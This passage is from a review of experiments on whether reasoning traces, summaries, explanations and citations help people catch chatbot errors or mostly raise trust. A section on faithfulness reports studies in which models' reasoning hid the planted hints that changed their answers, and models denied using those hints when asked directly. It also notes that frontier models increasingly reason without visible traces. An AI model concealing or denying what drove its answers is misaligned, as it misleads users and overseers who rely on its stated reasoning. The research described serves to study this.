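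The full-trace group's worse Brier score partly reflects its lower accuracy. A better test of whether people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones is how often a person was more confident in one of their right answers than in one of their wrong ones. Guessing would give 50%. The figures were only slightly better, at 59% with the answer alone, 56% with full traces and 59% with summaries, and the differences between groups were not significant. In every group, the average Brier score was worse than the 0.25 a person would get by always reporting 50% confidence.

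Fernandes and colleagues also tested an explanation for the overestimation. People who saw reasoning rated the chatbot as more interesting and exciting, and people who gave it higher ratings overestimated themselves more. Trust did not predict overestimation once these ratings were taken into account. The researchers suggest that people mistake a pleasant, fluent exchange for evidence that they have done well. The effect is small: these ratings account for about 0.14 of a problem, a fifth of the difference in overestimation between full traces and answers alone. Participants also rated the chatbot after estimating their scores, so believing that they had done well may have made them like it more.

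### How people used the reasoning

Participants described in their own words how they had used the chatbot. In the full-trace group, 35% mostly took their answers from the model. One wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 31% used the trace as a guide through the problem, and 21% worked out their own answer first and compared it with the model's. The trace was a burden for 10%. One asked the model to "dumb it down", and several asked for shorter text, in effect making their own summaries.

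In the summary group, 28% mostly took the model's answers, 39% used the summary as an aid and 29% compared it with their own reasoning. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a long trace may encourage people to leave the problem to the model because it looks thorough, while a summary leaves them more room to think. The differences are consistent with this, but gaps of about eight percentage points could easily arise by chance in groups of fewer than 200.

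Fewer than a third of people in either group described comparing the model's reasoning with their own, the use that could most plausibly catch its mistakes. Asking people about their habits also doesn't identify who does this well. Participants who said they plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking when working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did. The correlation was weak (0.18), but it is another reason to be wary of questionnaires on which people rate their own AI literacy.

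### Ignoring what one knows and misjudging how one did

The two experiments measured harms that can occur separately. Suppose the person with the old ulcer reads a neat explanation of platelets and stomach acid, forgets about the ulcer and takes the ibuprofen. They have failed to use their own knowledge, even if they feel unsure about the decision. Someone else might follow correct advice from the chatbot, making a sound decision, but then overestimate their ability to advise relatives on drug interactions. Telling people how many answers they got right would help with inflated self-assessment, but it wouldn't prompt them to use what they already know.

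Showing reasoning raised trust in both experiments, and a short version raised trust or agreement with the AI about as much as a longer one. Neither experiment found that reasoning helped people contribute what the AI was missing, which was inside information about a candidate in one and a better solution to a logic problem in the other.

Their main outcomes, agreement with the AI and the number of problems solved, are less useful for measuring overreliance because they don't separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Two people who would need quite different help could both score 6, one by accepting all five of the AI's right answers and correcting one wrong answer, and the other by accepting three right answers and correcting three wrong ones.

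Other experiments also found more reliance without better decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made about 6,400 decisions with the help of an AI's predictions about census and student data. They followed the AI more often when its prediction came with a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. Explanations written to be extremely persuasive did less to raise reliance than neutral ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

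In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving visual pattern puzzles who saw explanations from a language model agreed with 84% of the AI's right predictions but recovered from only 16% of its wrong ones. People who saw the AI's estimated probability of being right agreed with 76% and recovered from 38%. The explanations may have persuaded people whether the AI was right or wrong, but the difference in recovery narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055) and the difference in agreement was well short of it.

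### Does more reasoning have a larger effect?

In the hiring experiment, going from brief to extensive reasoning raised agreement by only 0.4 points. But even the extensive reasoning was short. In the paper's example, it has about 180 words and the brief version about 60, so at 20 words per second they took roughly nine and three seconds to appear. The finding is weak evidence about the effect of a trace that takes several minutes to read.

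Unlike tidy reasoning, raw traces can also contain false starts and second thoughts, which might make readers more cautious. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to visualize traces, some participants had more doubts after seeing repeated self-checks and hesitation in the trace. Most of the others became more confident and said this was because they understood the reasoning better. The questions were easy, and people judged 17 out of 18 answers correctly with the raw trace, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect on accuracy.

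In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people the same answers in six formats, including a direct answer, plain step-by-step reasoning and a plan followed by its execution. When asked how far they would rely on the reasoning, people gave plain steps 4.04 out of 5 and the direct answer 3.32. Every answer used for the trust ratings was correct, so a higher rating is not evidence of better judgement. More structure didn't raise the rating further. The format with a plan got 3.88, although slightly more people chose it than plain steps as their overall favourite.

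To isolate the effect of length, researchers would need to compare a model's raw trace with a summary of the same trace, which Fernandes and colleagues recommend as a follow-up. Palod and colleagues had already made such a comparison, but with far too few people to settle the question. So there is fair evidence that a short text is enough to raise trust, but very little on whether people make better or worse decisions with a full trace than with its summary.

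### Experiments in which explanations helped

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report one of the largest improvements. Their paper, *LLM4Trust*, is about using language models to predict trust between members of online networks. They gave 20 volunteers 12 questions about how much one member would trust another, each with a diagram of who trusts whom. Each question appeared twice, once with a model's step-by-step explanation and once without. The explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy by 28.97% and their confidence by 24.73%.

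The 28.97% gain in accuracy is probably a relative increase rather than a rise in percentage points. The volunteers gave 240 answers with explanations and 240 without, and no whole number of extra correct answers out of 240 equals 28.97 percentage points. A relative increase of that size would be a gain of about 13 or 18 points, which is still large.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing reasoning, though. Wang and colleagues hid the model's final answer to encourage careful reading, so people without an explanation had no help from the AI, while those with one could often work out the model's answer. The improvement may therefore come from getting the answer, which people could have been shown without any reasoning. The volunteers were also new to the task, and an explanation could have taught them its rules. Each question appeared twice, so people may also have carried over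 what they had worked out the first time.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment with an AI that combined several kinds of input, also reports a small gain. Appropriate reliance, the share of decisions in which people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice, rose from 61.8% with the overall advice alone to 63.9% with explanations. The AI was right in 75% of cases, so people could raise their score by following it more often.

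### Radiologists and step-by-step diagnoses

The best evidence for step-by-step reasoning comes from a study of experts. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and at least one scan. The cases came from a medical journal's image quiz, but the radiologists wrote their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three types of GPT-4 answer: its standard reply, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

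Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard reply (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2).

| Display | AI's diagnosis was right | Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was right | Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reply | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
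| Five diagnoses | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases where the AI's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong, and the figures for the list of five diagnoses refer to the top one. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors judge whether to follow the AI. The table supports this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, because radiologists given the list followed most of its wrong diagnoses. The comparison with the standard reply supports it only in part, because radiologists given step-by-step reasoning followed more of the right diagnoses but overrode wrong ones about as often as those given the standard reply.

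Part of the advantage may have come from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it more accurate by five percentage points, or one case in 20, which could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in all three formats, participants' accuracy was 90% with the standard reply, 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 96% with the list, and the effect of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. They argue that this check removes the cases in which the AI's help made the most difference. In a separate analysis of all the cases that adjusted for whether the AI was right, step-by-step reasoning still did better than the standard reply (p = 0.016).

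The standard reply could also include a short explanation. It averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step version. The experiment therefore shows that radiologists did better with a longer account than with a shorter one, whereas length had only a tiny effect on hiring decisions. A plausible reason is that a radiologist can look at the scan and check whether the described mass is there. Participants in the hiring experiment read reasoning that had no bearing on their extra information, so it didn't help them decide how much that information should count.

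### The same explanations for lay people and doctors

Professional judgement doesn't always prevent overreliance. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, a repost of a Computerworld article, describes an experiment in which people reviewing innovation proposals were more inclined to go along with a wrong AI decision when the AI explained it.

A study of skin conditions in *Nature Medicine* tested lay people and primary care physicians. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), explanations from a language model improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the AI's prediction alone did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with explanations and by 14.6% with the prediction alone. Explanations that only persuaded people to follow the AI would produce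 this pattern. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary from MIT's medical engineering institute (IMES), also attributes most of the lay participants' overall improvement to deference to the AI.

Wrong advice did not mislead the physicians in the same way, but explanations didn't make them more accurate than the prediction alone did. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with only the prediction, a difference that was not significant. DHInsights reports that the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they saw explanations. Lay people, however, often became more confident whether the AI was right or wrong.

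## Can readers judge the reasoning they are shown?

When the AI was wrong, the lay people in the skin study did worse if they were shown an explanation, which suggests they couldn't tell a bad explanation from a good one. Reasoning can be bad in two ways, and a careful reader may be able to spot only one of them.

Suppose the trace for the sertraline question includes the false claim that SSRIs have no effect on platelets. A reader who knows some pharmacology or looks it up can find this mistake. Now suppose the user mentions that a friend takes both medicines without trouble. The model gives a reassuring answer because of this remark, but the trace lists only pharmacological reasons, all of them true. This trace is unfaithful because it leaves out the remark that led to the answer, and readers can't discover the omission by reading the trace more carefully.

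A reasoning trace can contain errors without misrepresenting how the model reached its answer, and vice versa. For example, if a model writes down a false claim about platelets and bases its answer on it, the trace is wrong but faithful.

### Missing steps, contradictions and invented details

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice mistakes in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw a picture with a short description of a social situation, the model's step-by-step reasoning about it and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers first checked the reasoning for errors, then left some of it unchanged and planted one error in the rest. To create the error, they either deleted a step that the verdict depended on, made one step contradict another, or added a detail that was in neither the picture nor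 the description.

Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments. Half of the verdicts matched the label that human annotators had given the situation. The table calls these verdicts right and the others wrong, although moral questions don't always have an agreed answer.

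| Planted error | Reported an error | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and invented details but overlooked about 60% of the missing steps. Missing steps are harder to spot because there is no sentence to object to. Some readers may also have filled in a step themselves because it seemed obvious, as people do in conversation, so not every miss was necessarily careless.

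Trust fell with every kind of error, although the abstract warns of "blind trust". Among people who saw a right verdict, it dropped from 4.45 when the reasoning had no planted error to about 3 when it contained a contradiction or an invented detail. People who missed the planted error, however, trusted the system about as much (3.12) as people who saw reasoning without one (3.23), while those who reported an error rated their trust at only 1.99. The problem was that some people didn't notice the error, since those who noticed one generally took it into account.

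Park and colleagues also found a strong correlation (0.82) between agreeing with the verdict and trusting the system, and they conclude that people judge the system more by its verdict than by its reasoning. But the correlation can't show which causes which, since convincing reasoning could raise both agreement and trust. The wrong verdicts alone would also produce a strong correlation, because they cut agreement from 5.86 to 2.54 and trust from 4.45 to 1.97 even when the reasoning had no planted error.

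The split by verdict is better evidence, because the researchers decided who saw which verdict. A wrong verdict raised the share of people who reported an error by 17 to 27 percentage points, depending on the kind of reasoning, and by 23 points when the reasoning had no planted error. People seem to become suspicious of reasoning when they dislike its conclusion. Their suspicion may be justified, though, because reasoning that leads to a verdict most people reject probably contains a step they also reject, even if nothing is missing, contradictory or invented.

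This makes it harder to use reasoning to check an answer. If people look for mistakes in the reasoning because they doubt the conclusion, they will look least when a wrong answer sounds right to them. For instance, a sertraline user who expects one ibuprofen tablet to be harmless, and is told that it is, has little reason to search the reasoning for a missing step.

These detection rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because participants were asked directly whether there was an error, and chatbot users normally aren't.

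### Does confident wording hide mistakes?

Park and colleagues also varied the wording of the reasoning. Some people saw hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", and others saw confident phrases such as "without doubt". The share who reported an error was 50.4% with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Agreement and trust barely changed.

The paper describes this as confident wording suppressing people's scrutiny, but the averages appear to include reasoning without any planted error. The average across the three wordings is 46%, close to the 48% for all four kinds of reasoning in the table and well below the 58% for the three flawed kinds. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report any errors, including ones that weren't there. In signal detection terms, this would be a change in response bias and not necessarily in sensitivity.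 Some of the drop does seem to be a real loss in error detection, because the paper reports that the drop was largest for missing steps.

### How common are missing steps?

The finding about missing steps would matter most if models often left out steps. Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to look for errors in reasoning from six models, and they report missing steps in roughly 56% to 68% of it. But elsewhere they report that only 23% of GPT-5.2's own reasoning contained any error. Their automatic checker also wrongly flagged 20% of the reasoning they knew to be sound, so false alarms could account for most of the 23%. Missing steps may well be common, but these figures don't establish how common they are.

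The checker found far more of the missing steps when it was told what to look for. It found 31% when asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, and 79% when given definitions of the three kinds of error, with no increase in false alarms. A specific instruction to look for missing steps raised this to 90%, but the checker then also flagged half of the sound reasoning. The researchers didn't try giving the definitions to people, which would be easy to test.

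### A flawed argument for a right answer

In a smaller experiment, *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave 68 people six factual yes-or-no questions each. Every answer came with step-by-step reasoning, which was sound in half the trials and flawed in the rest. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, one expressing hesitation, or neither. One group saw the reasoning together with the answer, another saw it after a short delay, and a third had to click a button to see it.

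| Condition | Accepted the answer | Trust in the answer, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 94% | 4.09 |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% | 3.81 |
| Sentence expressing certainty | 96% | 4.14 |
| No such sentence | 91% | 3.97 |
| Sentence expressing hesitation | 84% | 3.75 |
| Shown with the answer | 89% | 3.92 |
| Shown after a delay | 95% | 3.91 |
| Shown on request | 88% | 4.03 |

The researchers wrote a sound and a flawed version of the reasoning for each question and changed nothing else. The answer appears to have been right in every trial, so the flawed reasoning apparently made people more cautious about correct answers. In the paper's example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the answer is no. The flawed reasoning is that Miami is in California but lies on the Atlantic, so it is not on the West Coast.

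The drop from 94% to 86% therefore means that people rejected more right answers, which is greater underreliance rather than better calibration. Someone who doesn't know where Miami is does have good reason to hesitate when the reasoning contradicts itself. But the experiment can't show whether this caution also protects people from wrong answers, because all the answers in it were right.

A single sentence about certainty changed acceptance by 12 points, more than the 8-point difference between sound and flawed reasoning. The researchers added these sentences regardless of whether the reasoning was sound, so relying on them could not help readers judge it. Chatbots can also express doubt in their answers, including medical ones, but this helps only if they express more doubt when an answer is more likely to be wrong.

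Sun and colleagues found no significant effect of when the reasoning appeared, but with about 23 people per group, this isn't strong evidence that timing doesn't matter. The 7-point gap between delayed and on-request reasoning has a 95% interval from about −2 to 16 points. They also don't report how many people in the on-request group clicked the button, so some of that group may have judged the answer without reading any reasoning.

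Many participants said afterwards that they had checked the reasoning step by step. One liked seeing which step had made an answer wrong. Several had noticed reasoning that didn't match the answer and found this off-putting. These comments show that some people read the reasoning critically, but not how often they catch a mistake.

### Finding the faulty step in a calculation

Mathematics gives a cleaner test, because each step is either right or wrong. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 university students to check ten solutions to word problems for schoolchildren. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error. Students who read the solutions as plain text judged 73.5% of them correctly and named the faulty step 66.1% of the time. Students who saw the same steps as a diagram they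 could click through, with each quantity in its own colour, judged 85.6% correctly and named the faulty step 85.2% of the time.

The first pair of numbers is a poor measure of how well students judged the solutions, because a student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%. Naming the faulty step is a better measure, since students can't do it by always giving the same answer. The paper reports the same statistical test result for three different outcomes, presumably by mistake, but its direct comparison of the diagram with plain text supports the difference in naming steps (p < 0.001). Each student saw only one correct solution, so the study can't show whether the diagram also made people see errors that weren't there.

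Even when students read the reasoning as plain text, they failed to name the faulty step about a third of the time. All had taken mathematics beyond high school, and they were checking four to seven steps of arithmetic that they could have done themselves. A lay reader is much less equipped to check claims about platelets.

Lim and colleagues, whose trust ratings for six reasoning formats appear above, also tested how well people found planted errors. People who read plain step-by-step reasoning identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the sound traces. People narrowly preferred a plan followed by its execution, but with that format they identified the faulty step 57.1% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 19.2% of the sound traces. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that make them worse at checking.

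The evidence for this is thin. The false-alarm rates are consistent with 2 and 5 traces out of 26, a difference of three judgments. The gap in how often people named the step with the error is much larger, but the researchers planted the errors separately in each format, so some may have been easier to spot. Each person also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and could compare them, whereas a chatbot user normally sees one version.

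*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well readers judge the answer, rather than whether they can find a faulty step. In the study, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems, half of which came with the model's justification. They were right 83.6% of the time from the answer alone and 80.9% of the time with the justification. The difference is four judgments out of 152, so the justification may have had no effect. The students had passed a mathematics test and could often work out the answer themselves, so the justification had little to add. Palod and colleagues deliberately recruited people who could not work out the answers themselves, and the displays seemed to give them some information.

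So seeing the reasoning probably helps most when readers can check the steps but wouldn't have come up with them unaided, as with the radiologists and their scans. Many people with a health question can neither come up with the steps nor check them.

Better models may also make mistakes that are harder to catch. Zhu and colleagues used three smaller language models as stand-ins for human readers, after finding that they agreed moderately well with the students when both could see the justification. The researchers selected wrong answers to school mathematics problems that the stand-ins had accepted when shown no justification. Once shown the justification, the stand-ins caught 72% of these errors from an early version of one model, and 60% from a later version that had been trained on which answers people prefer. The researchers suspect that this training makes wrong answers read more smoothly.

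Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to make errors that were harder to detect. This may be partly because strong models fail mainly on hard problems, which are hard to check no matter who solved them. Zhu and colleagues' measure adjusts for difficulty, but only by sorting answers into two groups, based on whether the stand-ins judged them correctly without a justification.

### Getting lost in a long trace

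The solutions in these experiments had only a few steps, while a reasoning model's trace can have more than a hundred. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, split 13 long traces into 2,030 sentences and found that 1,171 of them made a checkable claim, or about 90 per trace. At half a minute per claim, checking one trace would take about 45 minutes.

To see how people read reasoning traces, the researchers asked nine experienced users to work through a long one that contained errors. Most were AI researchers, engineers or students, and eight said they looked at traces sometimes or often. They paid more attention to some parts than others. One first checked whether the plan made sense, another went to the key assumptions and results, and a third looked for places where the model kept repeating itself.

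Several respondents complained that the trace was too long and had no summary. Four couldn't connect premises to conclusions, particularly where the model revised something or jumped to a new idea. When respondents doubted a claim, they searched the web or relied on what they already knew. The survey doesn't report how many errors they found, so it can't show which of these strategies work. It also doesn't show what first-time users would do, though they are unlikely to find the trace easier to follow.

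Two traces later in the same paper show why skimming is risky. In one, DeepSeek R1 tried to answer a question about a baseball player in the 1977 season and introduced some statistics with remarks such as "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the figures as fact, although nothing in between had confirmed them. Someone who read only the last part would have seen no sign of doubt. In a natural example of a missing step, the trace also brought up another player, Roy White, and dropped him without making the comparison that the question required.

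The other trace had 97 steps and concerned a subtraction puzzle. The model borrowed one from the thousands column but did not reduce that digit. This led to impossible values later, and the model repeatedly went back to adjust other digits. The participant who looked for repetition would have been searching in the right place here. But models also repeat and correct themselves on the way to right answers, so repetition is a clue about where to look but weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

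Software can narrow a reader's search for errors, but it still raises too many false alarms. The error detector that Chen, Sritharan and colleagues built found 80% of the faulty sentences on average, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. A simpler method, asking GPT-5 about each sentence, found 66%, and 43% of its flags were correct. Sixteen people who tried the full tool, which displays the flagged steps in diagrams, rated it highly for locating errors. No comparison group read plain text, so the ratings don't show that people found more errors with the tool.

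Reasoning summaries are shorter than full traces, but a summary of the baseball trace might well leave out the early doubts and the abandoned comparison, which would have given a reader the most reason to be suspicious.

### Sound reasoning that didn't produce the answer

None of this helps with unfaithful reasoning. Researchers detect it by changing something in the question and checking whether the answer changes with no mention of the cause in the reasoning.

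In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a series of worked examples in which the right option was always A, followed by a new question. The models became more likely to choose A, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 kinds of task. Their step-by-step reasoning gave other reasons for choosing A and almost never mentioned the pattern.

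These models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt told them to. Models that developers have trained to reason at length before answering might have been more forthcoming. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Their method compares two versions of each question:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again, but now the prompt contains a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
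3. If the model switches to C, the hint probably made the difference.
4. The researchers check whether the trace mentions using the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The traces that left it out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so readers can't assume that a longer trace is more faithful. A follow-up, *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (Walden, 2026), found that models often denied relying on such hints, even when asked about them directly. Asking a chatbot what influenced its answer may therefore not help a user who suspects that its trace is unfaithful.

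The percentages may not hold for other models or for everyday questions, because the researchers planted the hints and the models in the first two studies are now well behind the best ones. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning.

### Can people guess which step mattered?

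Even if a trace contained everything that influenced the answer, readers might misunderstand how its parts fit together. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took traces on simple arithmetic problems from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, another model whose reasoning is public. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed completely, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence on it.

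Eighty people with university degrees then saw 50 of these later sentences. For each, they tried to pick the influential sentence from four earlier ones, with the start of the rewritten version as a hint. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48%. People who took longer did no better, nor did those with a scientific background, a higher degree or more experience with AI. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time.

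Levy and colleagues call this a universal failure, but accuracy differed widely between models, which the average doesn't show. People were right 38% of the time with DeepSeek's traces, clearly better than guessing, and 21% of the time with Qwen's, worse than guessing. Something in Qwen's traces seems to have led readers to choose the wrong sentence. But there were only about 25 questions per model, so a few unusual questions could also explain much of the gap.

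The test also counts influences that a sensible reader would ignore. In the paper's example, a trace about a runner's weekly distance includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters", but the test counts "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" as the influential sentence. Without it, the model would have written something like "So first, maybe I should find" at that point. Readers who chose the sentence about sprint length were marked wrong, even though they had understood the argument. The models solved all of these problems, and the test doesn't measure whether deleting the filler would have changed the final answer.

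It does show that people can't work out how a model produced its text by reading it as they would a person's account. This finding is narrower than that of the hint experiments, in which a concealed influence changed the answer itself, but those experiments had no human readers.

### When does faithfulness matter to a reader?

In mathematics, a reader who can check the steps of a proof can sometimes ignore whether the trace is faithful. If every step is valid, the conclusion is true, however the model arrived at it.

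Advice about medicines is different, because the steps rest on facts that most readers can't verify and on a judgment about which facts matter. If the friend's lack of problems decided the answer, a list of true statements about platelets and stomach acid makes the model's assessment of the risk look more careful than it was. A doctor reading the sertraline trace might notice that it never mentions the dose, but the user might not, and could reasonably assume that the trace includes everything important.

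But the user can do what the researchers did: start a new conversation and ask the same question without mentioning the friend. A different answer would be a reason to ask a pharmacist, though a model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next. If the answer stays the same, mentioning the friend probably made no difference, but the answer could still be wrong.

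## Do sources, citations and knowledge graphs work differently from reasoning?

The main difference between a source and a reasoning trace is that someone other than the chatbot wrote the source, and the user can read it outside the conversation. A sertraline user who can't judge a claim about platelets can still open a health service's page on ibuprofen and read its advice for people on antidepressants. Faithfulness matters less here, as it does with a proof the reader can check, because a reliable page that supports the chatbot's advice is a good reason to follow it.

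But a link can make an answer look well founded even if nobody opens it. A statement that doctors back the chatbot can do the same, although it gives the user no page to open.

### How a source ends up next to an answer

A system that uses retrieval-augmented generation typically works like this:

1. It turns the user's question into a search.
2. It selects passages from the pages that the search finds.
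3. The model writes an answer from those passages.
4. The system attaches links to the whole answer or to individual sentences.

Mistakes can enter at any step, and opening the link exposes only some of them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, came across two examples while collecting answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. One answer said that a tetanus booster every ten years was recommended for people aged 19 to 26, but the linked article gave a much wider age range, so a reader who opened it could have caught the mistake. The other answer listed higher spending and lower taxes among the ways governments fight inflation, and cited an article on fighting *deflation*. That article probably does recommend these measures, so a reader would have had to notice that it was about the opposite problem.

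If a cited page is wrong, opening it makes things worse because it confirms the mistake. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) warns that a system can correctly cite a passage that is false, or misleading out of context.

### Sources and explanations for the same answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults eight hard questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered four correctly. Each person saw one right and one wrong answer in each of four formats: alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three clickable sources, and with both.

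In the table, H and F are again the shares of right and wrong answers that people accepted, and d′ and c are calculated from them using the earlier formulas.

| Format | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

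When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible.

Explanations made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. They moved c by a quarter of a point towards accepting, while the change in d′ was small enough to be chance. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, raising d′ by 0.49 (rough 95% interval 0.2 to 0.8) and leaving c almost unchanged. The same difference appeared in how many people wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question. With an explanation, 28% wanted to, both when the answer was right and when it was wrong. With sources, 34% wanted to when it was right and 47% when it was wrong.

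Even with sources, people were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they accepted two-thirds of the wrong answers. When Theta was wrong, sources also made people more confident in their final answers (5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92 for the answer alone), although most of those final answers were wrong.

Kim and colleagues also tested sources under unusually good conditions. They took links from Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, and added them to text that ChatGPT had written. The pages were real and relevant, and mostly accurate even when Theta's answer was wrong, so they gave users a good chance of spotting the mistake. In a retrieval system, a bad page may itself cause the wrong answer.

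The explanations were post-hoc, because the researchers told ChatGPT which answer to defend and asked it why that answer was correct. So the experiment is good evidence that sources work differently from a one-sided justification, but it doesn't show how they compare with a reasoning trace.

Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 percentage points and of wrong ones by 8.7. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, showing both is better than showing sources alone once the chatbot is right more than about 57% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time, sources alone are better only if accepting a wrong answer is at least 14 times as bad as rejecting a right one. That could well be true for questions about combining medicines, but it isn't for many everyday questions.

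### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of ChatGPT's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted the answer and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

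Kim and colleagues suggest drawing users' attention to such contradictions. This seems sensible, but they found the contradictions in ChatGPT's text instead of planting them, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. The 69.7% is also close to the 73% of wrong answers people accepted without an explanation, so the contradictions may only have cancelled out the explanations' persuasive effect.

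About seven in ten people still accepted an answer that contradicted its explanation. Unlike Park and colleagues, these researchers hadn't asked people to look for errors. Some people may have noticed the contradiction and accepted the answer anyway, but many probably never did the arithmetic.

### How much trust does a number in brackets add?

In Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw zero, one or five citations with each answer. Some people's citations linked to pages that a web search had found after the chatbot wrote its answer, while others' linked to pages chosen at random from those found for other participants' questions.

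Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not significant, so having any citation seems to matter more than having several.

The main analysis gives only weak support for the abstract's claim that trust rose even when the citations were random. Answers with relevant citations scored 0.39 points higher than answers without any, and answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than those with relevant ones. Answers with random citations therefore scored about 0.13 points higher than answers with none, with a rough interval from −0.1 to 0.3. The true interval is wider, because the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people.

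The study's design is better evidence that the quality of the citations hardly mattered. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and people saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over it, which they did for 10% of the answers with citations. For the other 90%, relevant and random citations looked the same.

Most of the 0.27-point gap in average trust between relevant and random citations is probably due to differences between the people in the two groups, or between the questions they asked. To explain the whole gap, checking a random citation would have had to lower trust by nearly three points each time. But answers whose random citations were checked still averaged 7.55, only about half a point below the average for all answers with citations. Trust in later answers didn't fall after someone had seen a random citation either. The experiment better supports the simpler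 conclusion that a bracketed citation number can raise trust slightly even when hardly anyone looks at the source.

Li and Aral tested visible links with a much larger sample. They showed 4,927 American adults answers to nine search queries, most of them about public policy. Of these adults, 814 saw Google's AI answers without links and 785 saw the same answers with links. Links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. Links had no significant effect on trust for the queries about vaccines and universal healthcare, although each query supplied only a ninth of the ratings.

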